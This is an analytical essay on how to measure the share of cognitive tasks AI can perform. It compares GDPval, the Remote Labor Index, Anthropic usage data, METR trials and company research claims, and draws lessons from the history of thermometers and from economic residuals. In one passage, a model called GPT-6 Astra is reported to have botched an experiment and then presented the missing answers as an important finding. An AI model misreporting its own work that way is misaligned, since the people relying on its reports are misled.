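Forecasters can also describe acceleration using only durations, for example by saying that AI took two years to go from 20% to 50% and one year to go from 50% to 100%. These durations stay the same when the scale changes too, but they indicate acceleration only if 50% is a sensible place to divide the range from 20% to 100%.

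Lewis names Davidson among those who set a threshold and extrapolate a trend up to it. He doesn't object to the method, but points out that the forecast depends on whether the threshold means what the forecaster says it does. The AI Futures Project, for instance, has extrapolated METR's 80% horizon to thresholds ranging from about three years to 125 years. These extremes are 5.4 doublings apart, so at one doubling every four months, choosing one over the other shifts the forecast by almost two years.

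Q16, a company that plans to publish a panel's quarterly assessment of AI, replied to Lewis that its headline number will be the panel's judgement of how close AI is to a defined threshold. It conceded that defining the threshold carries the same risk and that it hasn't solved this.

To date the 20% milestone, researchers would still need a fair sample of cognitive tasks, weights based on 2020 pay, and a way to tell whether AI can readily perform each task. However, their estimate would need to be accurate only near 20%. An error of three percentage points would shift the date by two or three months at the growth rate in the table's first year.

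An ordinal index could reduce the number of trials needed. If a higher index score always meant a higher task share, one set of trials on AI at the 20% level would show which score corresponds to that milestone, and anyone could then look up when AI reached it. Existing indices don't meet this condition, because they leave out specialised systems and because two models with the same score may be able to do different shares of the world's work.

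Even a perfect ordinal index could date the milestone only after AI had reached it. Trials on AI below the 20% level would show that the milestone lay ahead, but forecasting its date also requires a quantity whose trend continues. Training compute, time horizons and revenue are candidates. A forecaster who uses one of them must estimate its value when AI can do 20% of cognitive tasks, but doesn't have to show that it is proportional to capability.

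## What studies of real work can show

Nobody has run the year-long trials that would show when AI reaches 20% of cognitive tasks, but several groups have run less demanding studies. Some give AI copies of jobs that people were paid to do. Others count the tasks people give to AI, rate which tasks it could do, or time workers with and without it. The studies report percentages from about 16% to 94%, largely because they measure different things.

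### Tasks from 44 occupations

OpenAI's test *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is modelled on office work. It covers 44 occupations from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. These are the occupations with the highest total pay in each sector, limited to those in which at least 60% of the tasks are digital. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, 1,320 in all, based on their own work. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment maker has to prepare a quote for a client from a price list. An average task takes an expert about seven hours.

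For the published results, experts graded 220 of the tasks, five from each occupation. A grader from the same occupation reads the request and ranks unlabelled work from a person and from AI models, which usually takes more than an hour. Graders could sometimes still tell which work was Grok's, because Grok sometimes named itself. At launch the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human expert in 47.6% of comparisons. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that the record had reached 74% by February 2026, with GPT-5.2 Pro winning 60% of its comparisons and tying 14%. OpenAI now also uses an internal successor, GDPval v2. *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher on it than the previous Astra. The new version uses longer projects, so its scores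 aren't comparable with those from the original.

If graders compared two equally good experts and called 14% of the comparisons ties, each expert would win or tie 57% of the time. At the same rate of ties, the AI's score of 74% means that graders preferred its work in 60% of comparisons and the expert's in 26%, so they chose the AI's work more than twice as often.

But this doesn't show that AI can reliably do 74% of the tasks. The model might beat the expert every time on 74% of them and lose every time on the rest, in which case firms could hand over the first group. Or it might have a 74% chance of winning on each task, in which case somebody has to check everything. Patwardhan and colleagues calculate how much time an expert could save by trying the model first and doing the task personally if the result isn't good enough. If checking takes an hour and the model succeeds 74% of the time,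 a seven-hour task takes the expert 1 + 0.26 × 7 = 2.8 hours on average. This saves 60% of the expert's time, but the expert still has to work on every task.

The tasks also leave out some of the difficulty of real work. The prompt contains all the context, whereas employees often spend much of their time working out what the boss or the client wants. Patwardhan and colleagues excluded tasks that depend on talking to other people, on proprietary software or on a lot of unwritten knowledge, and models did worse when the prompt gave less context. But the models were tested without the year of adjustments allowed under the definition of "readily". A prompt that told GPT-5 to check its files for errors raised its win rate by five percentage points, and a firm with a year to make adjustments would probably find larger gains.

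### Whole freelance projects

The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and the data company Scale AI built a test from work that clients had bought. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) contains 240 projects, mostly from freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork. Each includes the client's brief, the accompanying files and the freelancer's finished work. The projects were worth about $144,000 in total, and took a mean of 29 hours and a median of 11.5. In one, the client wanted a 3D model of a set of earbuds with five animations of their features.

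Three evaluators compare the AI's version with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The percentage of projects that pass is the automation rate. At launch, the best agent, Manus, reached 2.5% (six projects). *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, published by the Center for AI Safety less than a year later, reports rates of 15.8% (38 projects) for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5.

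Some of this rise came from giving the agents more time and better tools. Brand and Burnham report that the first agents had one hour per project and little of the relevant software. The newer ones had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticised the work until the work passed. Davidson's definition allows for engineering of this kind, so the later results are closer to what he meant, but they don't show how much the models themselves improved.

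The automation rate also excludes the cost of the AI. Fable 5 had a budget of up to $150 per project, while the median project had cost $200 when done by a person. For many of the cheaper projects, a client might have saved little or nothing by using the AI. Mazeika and colleagues also measure "autoflation", which counts an AI's success only if it was cheaper than the freelancer.

The launch results show how much the choice of weights matters. Manus completed 2.5% of the projects but earned $1,720, or 1.2% of the total pay available. Grok 4 completed more projects than GPT-5 but earned less, $858 against $1,180. Davidson's formula would weight projects by pay, which would put GPT-5 ahead of Grok 4.

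The projects are also a fixed sample of past work. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork published in November 2026, found that demand for freelance services is shifting and that projects involving AI have larger budgets and take more hours. The index therefore describes less and less of what clients buy, but its results stay comparable over time, as with Davidson's 2020 weights.

### Why the two tests disagree

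GPT-5.2 scored 71% on GDPval and 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index. Both tests compare the model's work with a professional's and count a tie as a success, so differences in grading probably explain little of the gap.

Length doesn't seem to be the explanation, although the freelance projects take people about four times as long and Brand and Burnham thought this contributed. The Center for AI Safety later found that the newer models' success rate on the index doesn't fall as the human working time rises, and may even rise slightly. This result also casts doubt on METR's time horizon as a general measure, and on Tadepalli's method of turning it into a share of tasks, which assumes that AI can do everything below a certain length. Among these projects, the models fail at some that are quick for a skilled person, such as transcribing music, and succeed at some that take a person hours, such as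 writing code.

A third test, APEX-Agents, gives similar evidence. It uses two-hour tasks from investment banking, consulting and corporate law, with the relevant files mixed in among irrelevant ones. The best model scored 30% in February 2026, far below the record on GDPval's seven-hour tasks. However, the APEX-Agents tasks had been revised to make them harder for AI, which may explain the low score.

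The type of work explains more. GDPval's tasks are mostly research and writing, which the model submits as text or office documents. Evaluators must be able to view or hear Remote Labor Index results in a web browser, which favours design, animation, architecture and audio. Current models are weak at much of this. In the launch tests, 36% of the AI's deliverables were incomplete and 18% had corrupted files. One video lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes. The few successes included written reports and code for interactive charts, which resemble the work in GDPval.

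So both scores can be correct for the work they sample. If 90% of an economy's computer work resembled GDPval and 10% resembled the Remote Labor Index, GPT-5.2's combined score would be about 64%. If the proportions were reversed, it would be 9%. Neither research group claims to know the actual proportions.

### Work that is nearly good enough

Epoch AI tested models on its staff's regular work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) scored each result against a list of what they would expect from an employee. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the requirements on average, but Epoch would have rejected or sent back every result. In one experiment, Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding about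 the models.

The models did 65% of the work by one count and none of it by another. The task share needs the second kind of count, since AI either can or can't readily perform a given task. But zero is also misleading, because Epoch had already removed a task that AI does well. Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable basic chart at the first attempt, so Epoch dropped chart-making from the test and now partly automates it. If researchers drop each task as AI masters it, the score on the remaining ones can stay near zero indefinitely. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that in a later round none of six models met the employee standard, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's capability index.

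If many tasks are stuck at two thirds of the required quality, the task share could also rise suddenly once models improve a little more. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) looked for such jumps using over 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers, covering more than 6,000 text-based tasks from O*NET. It found that AI improves continuously and broadly, with little evidence of abrupt improvement on narrow sets of tasks. This is some evidence against a sudden rise, at least for written work. But the sample contains only tasks that a language model could plausibly address, so it can't show when AI will start to manage the others.

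### What people hand to AI

AI companies have records of what their customers use AI for, and these records cover far more kinds of work than any test. In the Anthropic Economic Index, software matches conversations with Claude to tasks in O*NET. According to Bug.hr's *Anthropicov Ekonomski indeks, prvi sustavan pregled utjecaja AI-ja na tržište rada*, the index's first edition, in 2025, covered millions of conversations and about 20,000 tasks. In 36% of occupations, people used AI for at least a quarter of the tasks.

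The index also distinguishes between people who work on a task with Claude and people who hand the task over to it. In the first edition, 57% of use was cooperative. InfoCom's *Το εισόδημα καθορίζει την υιοθέτηση της ΑΙ, βαθαίνοντας το οικονομικό χάσμα* (2025) reports that by September 2025 handing over had moved slightly ahead, 49.1% to 47%. Among businesses that connect their own software to Claude, handing over made up 77% of use.

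These are percentages of use, so they would be the same if people used Claude for a thousandth as much work. A task's percentage can also fall while AI does more of that task. InfoCom reports that management tasks dropped from 5% to 3% of conversations. If total conversations tripled over the same period, the number of management conversations rose by 80%.

A conversation also doesn't show that Claude did the job. Someone who asks three times because the first two answers were useless leaves more of a record than someone who gets a good answer at once. Anthropic has since added estimates of how often Claude succeeds, arguing that success rates give a better picture of which tasks might be automated. These estimates help with the tasks people bring to Claude, but there is still no record of work that nobody has thought of giving it or that an employer forbids. The first edition also covered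 only free and Pro accounts, couldn't always separate work from private use, and probably overrepresented programming because of how Anthropic markets Claude.

### Ratings of what AI could do

Exposure ratings cover tasks that nobody has tried with AI. A person or a language model reads a short description of each task and judges whether AI could help with it. In the best-known ratings, Eloundou and colleagues (2023) called a task exposed if a language model could at least halve the time it takes without lowering the quality. One version of their measure, β, gives half weight to tasks that would require building extra software around the model.

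Anthropic has compared these ratings with its usage data, showing how far actual use differs from theoretical potential. That potential, measured as exposure by β, is 94% for computer and mathematical occupations and 90% for office and administrative occupations.

The ratings come closest to covering a full list of tasks, and their allowance for extra software resembles Davidson's "readily". But the standard is much lower than his. If AI halved the time for 94% of the work in an occupation, people would still put in 53% of the original hours, and AI might not be able to take over a single task. The raters also judge each task from a one-sentence description. "Advise clients on investments", for example, leaves out how often the client changes their mind and what happens when the advice is wrong.

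Anthropic also uses different weights in its averages. It weights tasks by the time people spend on them and occupations by the number of people they employ. An occupation with a million workers earning $30,000 a year therefore counts five times as much as one with 200,000 workers earning $150,000, while under Davidson's formula the two count the same.

### Timing software developers

A 2025 METR trial measured how AI affects people's work, rather than what AI could do or what people ask it to do. In the trial, 16 experienced developers did 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. The developers took 19% longer on tasks where they could use AI, but afterwards they believed it had made them about 20% faster.

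METR then ran a larger trial with newer tools, and its 2026 results are the speed-ups of 1.04 to 1.2 that the AI Futures Project used. Keen AI users were less likely to join, and some developers who did join held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. AI probably helps most on those tasks, which is another reason to think the true speed-up was larger.

The first result is a reason to be cautious about surveys, including the Anthropic survey in which the average answer was a fourfold speed-up. It is much weaker evidence about the task share, because an AI may be able to do a task and still slow down a developer who knows the project well, when explaining the task and checking the result take longer than doing it.

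Large gains in one part of a job may produce much smaller gains in the finished product. In September 2026, MIT Sloan described research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang which found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. This may be because the rest of the work did not speed up, an effect described by Amdahl's law. If writing code is 36% of the work behind a release, and developers do that part 2.8 times as fast and everything else at the old speed, they produce releases 1.3 times as fast. But the same figures would appear if much of the extra code were worthless, in which case counting code would overstate AI's contribution. They would also appear if developers used the time saved to improve existing programs, in which case counting releases would understate it.

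### What AI companies report about their own research

Davidson gave AI research its own share. Outsiders can't observe this work, so the figures come from the companies. Tadepalli notes that the companies have no agreed measure of research automation and that each reports different statistics.

Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. "Leads" means that Claude is in charge of the task while people supervise. The same month, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks, under human direction, that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to Help Net Security, people still had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

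Anthropic's figure is the share of work that AI leads, while OpenAI's is a level of task difficulty. If a laboratory's AI reliably completed three-day tasks but a researcher chose and directed each one, the laboratory would have an intern in OpenAI's sense, even though AI might lead none of the work. Another laboratory could let AI run a quarter of its work and still have no intern, if that work were all routine jobs that take an hour. Converting one claim into the other requires a list of the tasks and how long each takes.

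The share of jobs that Claude leads at Anthropic can also rise even if Claude doesn't improve. If Claude leads 26 jobs out of 100 and the company then runs twice as many of those jobs because they have become cheaper, Claude leads 52 out of 126, or 41%. Giving each type of job a fixed weight would prevent this. The increase from under 1% to 26% in six months may therefore reflect better models, more willingness to delegate and more of the work that Claude is good at.

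Anthropic also acknowledges that it used its own models to make the ratings. The Center for AI Safety adjusted an AI judge to agree with human evaluators on older models, but the judge overrated newer ones. It gave GPT-5.5 an automation rate of 17.9% and Opus 4.8 a rate of 18.8%, while human evaluators gave them 6.3% and 8.3%. It missed, for example, that one of GPT-5.5's pictures of a bathroom came from an image generator and not from the 3D model the client had ordered. Deciding who led a piece of research is a different task, but if Anthropic's ratings were inflated by a similar proportion, the 26% would fall to about 10%.

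Even if the 26% figure were accurate, it would be a share of one company's research, and all research on AI software accounts for only a tiny fraction of the world's pay.

### The measures side by side

The last column of the table shows whether each measure would probably be too high or too low as an estimate of the share of all cognitive tasks that AI can readily perform.

| Measure | Tasks sampled | Weights | Systems covered | Records | Likely error |
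|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Self-contained computer tasks in 44 US occupations | Each graded task equal | One model at a time | Ability | Too high |
| Remote Labor Index | Freelance projects, mostly visual or audio | Each project equal | One agent at a time | Ability | Too low |
| Anthropic Economic Index | Whatever users bring to Claude | Number of conversations | Claude | Use | Too low where few have tried AI |
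| Exposure ratings | O*NET task descriptions | Time and employment | An imagined language model with extra software | Judged ability | Too high |
| METR's trials | Programming on open-source projects | Each task equal | The developers' AI tools | Effect | Too low |
| Code and releases | Software projects | Amount of code, or number of releases | AI coding tools | Effect | Code too high, releases too low |
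| Anthropic's research share | Its own AI research | Share of the company's work | Claude | Use | Too high |
| OpenAI's research intern | Well-defined research tasks of a few days | None | OpenAI's own system | Ability | Not a percentage |

Some of these directions of bias are guesses. The Remote Labor Index figure is probably too low because the index favours the kinds of output that models are worst at producing. But it also leaves out tutoring, project management and other work with people, and AI might do even worse at those. Anthropic's share is probably too high because its staff are unusually keen to use AI and much of their work is programming.

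None of the measures covers all AI systems together. When GDPval came out, Claude Opus 4.1 was best at layout and GPT-5 at accuracy, so a firm that chose the better model for each task would probably have beaten the 47.6% that Claude scored alone.

Averaging these figures would not cancel out their errors, because they measure different things and the tests share many of the same omissions, such as work that depends on long contact with colleagues or clients. Averaging several thermometers works because they all measure the temperature of the same room and their errors are unrelated. The average of 74%, 15.8%, 94% and 26% is about 52%, and including the 90% exposure of office work raises it to 60%, even though no AI has changed.

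Workers in the 44 occupations GDPval covers earn about $3 trillion a year, only 6% of Davidson's figure of $50 trillion for the world's pay. Counting the same jobs in other countries would raise that share. Even if AI could readily perform exactly 74% of the work in these occupations, the task share could be anywhere from 4%, if AI could do nothing else, to 98%, if it could do everything else. Both extremes are absurd, but more tests on the same occupations would hardly narrow the range.

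## What it means to be real but not directly observable

Davidson concedes that nobody can straightforwardly measure most of the quantities in his growth model, but he thinks they will have "meaningful analogues" in the real world. For the task share, having such an analogue could mean three things, and different evidence would bear on each.

Davidson could mean that there is a fact about which tasks AI can readily perform, whether or not anybody finds out. A hospital either could or couldn't get AI to write its letters within a year, just as a glass that nobody dropped either would or wouldn't have broken. To test this, several organisations could try to hand the same task to the same AI. If ten hospitals tried and all succeeded, the answer would be clear. If only five succeeded, the answer would depend on the hospital, and his definition has no rule for choosing a hospital.

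He could also mean that the variable in his model tracks this fact closely. In the model, effective training compute determines the task share, so two AIs with the same effective compute can do the same share of tasks. Ord gives a reason to doubt this. Much recent progress has come from training on problems whose answers a computer can check, and performance on other work may level off however much compute developers use. To test the model, researchers would have to measure the share on at least three dates and compare the results with the curve. Two measurements wouldn't be enough because the curve has two adjustable numbers, the compute required for 100% of tasks and the size of the gap, so a forecaster could make it fit almost any two.

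Finally, the variable could be no more than a useful summary. No household contains 2.4 people, but a planner who knows the average household size can estimate how many homes a town needs. Forecasters could drop the task share if it predicted wages and the speed of research no better than training compute alone does. If it predicted either one better, it would be worth having even if many of the judgements about individual tasks were arbitrary.

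Davidson's forecast of a three-year takeoff depends on the variable tracking real abilities at least roughly. If the percentage is only a summary, the three years are just the time it takes to get from one amount of training compute to another, and someone still has to show what AI can do with each amount.

Among his other quantities, the number of AGIs the world could run should become easier to measure, because once an AGI exists, its developer can see how much computation it uses. Cognitive output will probably become harder to measure, because it depends on a comparison with what people would achieve without recent AI, and fewer people each year will be used to working without it. METR has already had trouble finding developers willing to do so.

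### Thermometers that disagreed

Scientists used thermometers for more than a century before they had thermodynamics, the theory that now defines temperature. In 1693 the astronomer Edmond Halley complained that each maker marked his instruments by his own standard, according to NYU's course notes on the philosopher Hasok Chang's book *Inventing Temperature*. Fixed points, such as the freezing and boiling points of water, gave makers a common standard. But thermometers that agreed at both points could still disagree in between, as these readings from the same notes show.

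| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0°C | 0°C | 0°C |
| 25°C | 22°C | 5°C |
| 50°C | 44°C | 26°C |
| 75°C | 70°C | 57°C |
| 100°C | 100°C | 100°C |

To find out which liquid expands evenly as it warms, people had to compare its volume with the true temperature, which they could learn only by using a thermometer. Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement. It arises whenever people infer a hidden quantity from a visible one by a rule they can't check independently. Measuring the task share raises the same problem, because nobody can check a rule for converting benchmark scores or training compute into a share of tasks without already knowing the share.

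Jean-André De Luc tried to solve the problem in 1772 by mixing hot and cold water. He expected equal amounts of water at the freezing and boiling points to reach a temperature halfway between, which was 40 on his 80-degree scale. For this mixture, a mercury thermometer read 38.6, an alcohol thermometer 33.7 and a water thermometer 19.2, so he chose mercury. However, his calculation assumed that every degree of warming takes the same amount of heat. John Dalton thought the mixtures were really hotter than De Luc had calculated, and René-Just Haüy thought they were colder. Both relied on theories in which heat was a fluid called caloric, which doesn't exist.

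In the 1840s Henri Victor Regnault made progress with a more modest test that needed little theory. If a type of thermometer is accurate, all thermometers of that type must at least agree with each other. Mercury thermometers failed this test. When an air thermometer read 350°C, a mercury thermometer made with ordinary glass read 354°C and one made with crystal read 360.5°C. Two air thermometers filled to different densities agreed to within 0.3 degrees up to about 340°C, so Regnault used air. Their agreement didn't prove that air expands evenly, and a thermometer filled with a different gas read about 3 degrees lower at 320°C. According to Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable*, the modern answer comes from theory, in which the behaviour of an ideal gas is linearly related to absolute temperature.

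AI researchers could copy Regnault's test now. They could write rules for choosing and grading tasks, ask two teams to build benchmarks independently from those rules, and give both benchmarks to the same models. If a model scored 70% on one and 45% on the other, neither score would be a sound basis for estimating the model's share of the world's work.

Agreement wouldn't prove the tests right, though. The potter Josiah Wedgwood measured furnace heat by how much pieces of clay shrank, and his critics preferred other methods. According to NYU's notes, Chang thinks the critics' standards were as poorly established as Wedgwood's, and that their main strength was that they agreed with each other.

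Heat and AI capability also differ. The three liquids gave different distances between temperatures, but they would put any two baths in the same order, except very near freezing point, where water shrinks as it warms. AI tests can differ even on the order, since GPT-6 Astra is ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 in mathematics and behind it in software engineering. Developers can also train their models to do well on a popular test, whereas heat doesn't respond to thermometers.

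### A residual and a revised estimate

Economists rely on two unobserved quantities of their own. Total factor productivity is the part of economic growth that they can't attribute to more labour or more capital:

productivity growth = output growth − (capital's share of income × capital growth) − (labour's share of income × labour growth)

Suppose output grows by 3%, capital by 4% and labour by 1%, and capital earns 30% of income. Productivity growth is then 3 − 1.2 − 0.7, or 1.1%. Economists usually interpret this residual as better technology and organisation, but it also contains every error in the other numbers. If capital really grew by 5%, productivity grew by only 0.8%. In a recession, statisticians still count half-idle factories as capital, so measured productivity can fall even though technology and organisation are no worse. When Robert Solow applied this method to the United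 States in 1957, the residual accounted for about seven eighths of the growth in output per hour since 1909.

AI forecasters already use a residual of this kind, called algorithmic efficiency. It is the progress left over after they account for growth in computing power, so it can include the effects of better training data. The estimates that Tadepalli collected differ widely, partly because researchers disagree about what belongs in the residual.

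But calculating a residual requires a known total. Economists have GDP, while no equivalent measure exists for AI as a whole. Researchers who estimate algorithmic efficiency use something narrower, such as a fixed score on one benchmark, so their estimates apply only to the abilities that benchmark tests.

Potential output is closer to the task share, because it also concerns what could happen. It is the amount an economy could produce by using its workers and machines at a normal rate, without pushing up inflation. Economists can estimate it by drawing a smooth trend through past output, but later data can change these estimates a great deal. Suppose output is 100 and the trend is at 99, so the economy seems to be 1% above its potential. Output then falls to 95 and stays there for years. A trend through the longer series might put the earlier year's potential at 96, so that the economy had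 been about 4% above it. Athanasios Orphanides and Simon van Norden found in 2002 that revisions to American estimates were about as large as the estimated gaps between actual and potential output. The revisions came mostly from the difficulty of locating a trend at its latest point.

Anyone who estimates what AI can do today is also at the latest point of a trend. Unlike economists, who can't rerun the economy of 2007, AI researchers can rerun an old model if its developer has kept it. If firms in 2029 easily handed a task to a model from 2026, that would be good evidence that the model could have done it in 2026. It wouldn't be conclusive, since the engineers would have three more years of tools and experience.

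Economists can treat rising inflation as a sign that output has exceeded its potential, but no similar symptom appears when AI could do far more than firms use it for. Potential output is also usually within a few per cent of actual output, so an economist who assumed the two were equal wouldn't be very wrong, whereas the share of work AI could do may be many times the share it does.

### Whether there is anything behind the measures

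On a deflationary view, a model has a time horizon, a score on GDPval and a place on Epoch AI's index, and there is no further fact about how capable it is. The physicist Ernst Mach took a similar view of thermometers in 1896. He held that there was no fact about which liquid expands most evenly until people chose one as the standard, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*.

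People can still have good reasons for choosing a particular scale. One option in NYU's notes is to choose the thermometer that makes the laws of physics simplest. Forecasters do something similar if they prefer the logarithm of the time horizon because its trend is nearly straight. But then they can't present the straight line as a discovery about AI. They would discover something only by seeing whether later models stay on the line.

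The best argument for the deflationary view is that people don't agree on what they are trying to measure. Ord points out that even those who think intelligence is real and important disagree about what it is. François Chollet, for example, defines it as the ability to learn new skills efficiently. On that definition, a system that learned ten skills from very little data could be more intelligent than one that needed most of the internet to learn a hundred. Even people who agreed on the concept would have to decide how much each ability counts. Tests of the same model can also give very different results, as GDPval and the Remote Labor Index did for GPT-5.2.

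This is a strong argument against assuming a single general ability, but the task share doesn't require one. The value of a shop's stock is a meaningful total even if the shop sells both apples and nails, provided everyone uses the same price list. Similarly, if there is a fact about whether AI can do each task, there is also a fact about how much people earned in 2020 from the tasks AI can do. A deflationist can accept all this and still deny, rightly it seems, that 2020 pay is the one correct way to weight the tasks.

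Realists reply that a vague concept can become precise as theory and instruments improve together, a process Chang calls epistemic iteration. *Epistemic Loops and Measurement Realism* (Isaac, 2019) describes this process for temperature. People first judged heat by touch. They noticed that fluids changed volume roughly as things felt hotter or colder, and used this to build instruments. The instruments then showed where touch was wrong. Caves, for example, feel warmer in winter but are actually warmer in summer. METR's first trial similarly corrected software developers' impressions of AI.

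Chang doesn't conclude that later measurements are closer to the truth, since nobody can independently compare a reading with the true temperature. Isaac defends a limited realism, and one of his main examples is Avogadro's constant, the number of particles in a mole, a standard amount of a substance. Jean Perrin estimated it from Brownian motion, the random jiggling of tiny particles in a fluid. Robert Millikan calculated it from the charge of the electron, which he measured with oil drops in an experiment where Brownian motion was only a source of noise. The two methods relied on different theories and gave similar values, and by 2014 physicists had measured the constant to at least nine significant figures. Isaac argues that scientists can't produce such agreement by adjusting their definitions. He takes this agreement as evidence of something fixed in the world, even if the theories that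 describe it change.

Nobody can yet make this argument for AI capability. The closest case is that Epoch AI's index predicts METR's time horizons well. But both depend on technical tasks that a computer can usually score, so they are less independent than Perrin's and Millikan's measurements, which relied on different phenomena.

Isaac also discusses coordinated universal time, an average over many atomic clocks that gives more weight to clocks that have agreed well with earlier averages. Agreement alone would show only that the clocks were consistent with each other, but separate measurements of caesium atoms tie the average to a physical process. An index built from benchmarks that rise and fall together has no comparable measurement to tie it to something outside the benchmarks.

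Trials of real work might one day provide such a check. The realist's case would be strong if trials, usage records and the speed of research each gave an estimate of the task share, and these estimates converged as the methods improved. Existing studies of real work measure too many different things for this comparison.

### A direct measurement, step by step

To measure collective capability directly, a group of governments would first need a census of paid work from which to sample tasks. The main obstacle is cost, since observers would have to follow workers and record what they do. Some law firms and defence ministries would also refuse to take part, to protect their secrets. Nobody can go back and observe people working in 2020, so researchers would have to observe current work and adjust it to 2020 pay. They would also need to decide where one task ends and the next begins, because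 the concept leaves this undefined. One possible rule is that a task is whatever a worker completes before handing it to somebody else.

Next, organisations would spend a year trying to adapt AI to each sampled task. The researchers would have to assign the tasks, because volunteers would choose ones they expected to go well. If each trial employed eight people at $250,000 a year, a thousand trials would cost $2 billion. That is a huge sum for a social science study, but only 0.02% of the $10 trillion a year that Davidson thinks AI could add by automating 20% of cognitive tasks.

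Time is a more difficult obstacle, because the results would be a year out of date. Letting the organisations switch to newer AI wouldn't solve this, since the results then wouldn't describe AI at any particular date. The researchers could get earlier estimates by starting some trials every month and watching how they progressed. For example, suppose half of the successes in past trials came by the third month. If 10% of the current trials have succeeded by then, about 20% will probably succeed by the end of the year. But if newer AI is quicker to install, more of the successes will come early and this estimate will be too high.

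The trials would also have to include unreleased systems, but secrecy makes this difficult. Companies could hardly lend an unreleased model to a thousand organisations for a year, since that would amount to releasing it. They would probably have to run the AI on their own computers and let outside inspectors watch. Military systems would be even harder to include.

Counting runtime compute would be easier. Researchers could measure in each successful trial how much computing power the AI needed to replace an hour of human work, which would remove much of the several-hundred-fold uncertainty about the number of AI workers. AI companies would also have to disclose how many chips they use to run models, and the researchers would have to decide whether to count chips that are training new ones. Epoch AI's estimates suggest that OpenAI could have roughly doubled its runtime compute in 2025 by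 stopping all research and training.

Finally, the researchers would combine the results. If they sampled tasks in proportion to 2020 pay, the task share would be the percentage of trials that succeeded. They would then use the chip counts to calculate how much of that work AI could take over completely, which is the full-automation share.

This calculation is simple, but trials of one task at a time would miss what AI could do if, for example, every firm automated its bookkeeping at once and auditors and tax offices also changed how they worked. Davidson's definition doesn't specify whether firms automate tasks one at a time or all together. The only way to test the second case would be for firms to actually automate everything together.

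### Obstacles that need a decision

With enough money, researchers could run the census and the trials. Laws or agreements could overcome much of the secrecy, and METR has already examined unreleased models at Anthropic, although it couldn't publish all its evidence. These obstacles explain why nobody has measured the task share, but they don't make it unmeasurable in principle.

The delay comes partly from the definition, though it also seems to be a practical problem. If organisations have a year to adapt the AI, nobody can be certain that it has failed at a task until the year is over. A three-month limit would give results sooner, but the same AI would succeed at a smaller share of tasks.

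Other questions would remain even with complete data. Suppose the researchers run 1,000 trials on tasks sampled in proportion to pay, and count successes by increasingly strict rules.

| What counts as success | Successful trials | Task share |
|---|---|---|
| AI does the work, whatever it costs to run | 400 | 40% |
| It also costs less to run than a worker's pay | 300 | 30% |
| The organisation also recovers the cost of the changes | 220 | 22% |
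| All of this happens within three months | 90 | 9% |

Every row is true of the same AI. Davidson measures takeoff from a share of 20%, so takeoff has begun if we use any of three rows, but not if we use the fourth. More trials would make each percentage more precise, but we still wouldn't know which one to use. This uncertainty comes from a vague definition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, researchers who study physical measurement call it "definitional uncertainty".

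Researchers also have to decide how much runtime compute to allow per task. In Chang's account, Regnault's test assumed that a real property has only one value in a given situation. An AI might do 30% of tasks with a minute of computing on each, and 45% with a day. Both values fit this principle if the amount of compute is part of the situation. Water boils at different temperatures at different pressures, so physicists state the pressure, and AI researchers could state the amount of compute in the same way.

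The task share cannot measure how far AI surpasses people at tasks it can already do under any choice of rules. That would require a different quantity.

Economists had to make similar decisions before they could measure output. GDP leaves out unpaid housework but includes the rent that homeowners would pay if they rented their homes. People still argue about these choices, but statisticians apply the same ones every year, so they can calculate how fast output grows. Researchers could adopt fixed rules for the task share too. They should do so before the trials begin. Otherwise, a company that wanted takeoff to look close or far away could choose the row of the table that suited it.
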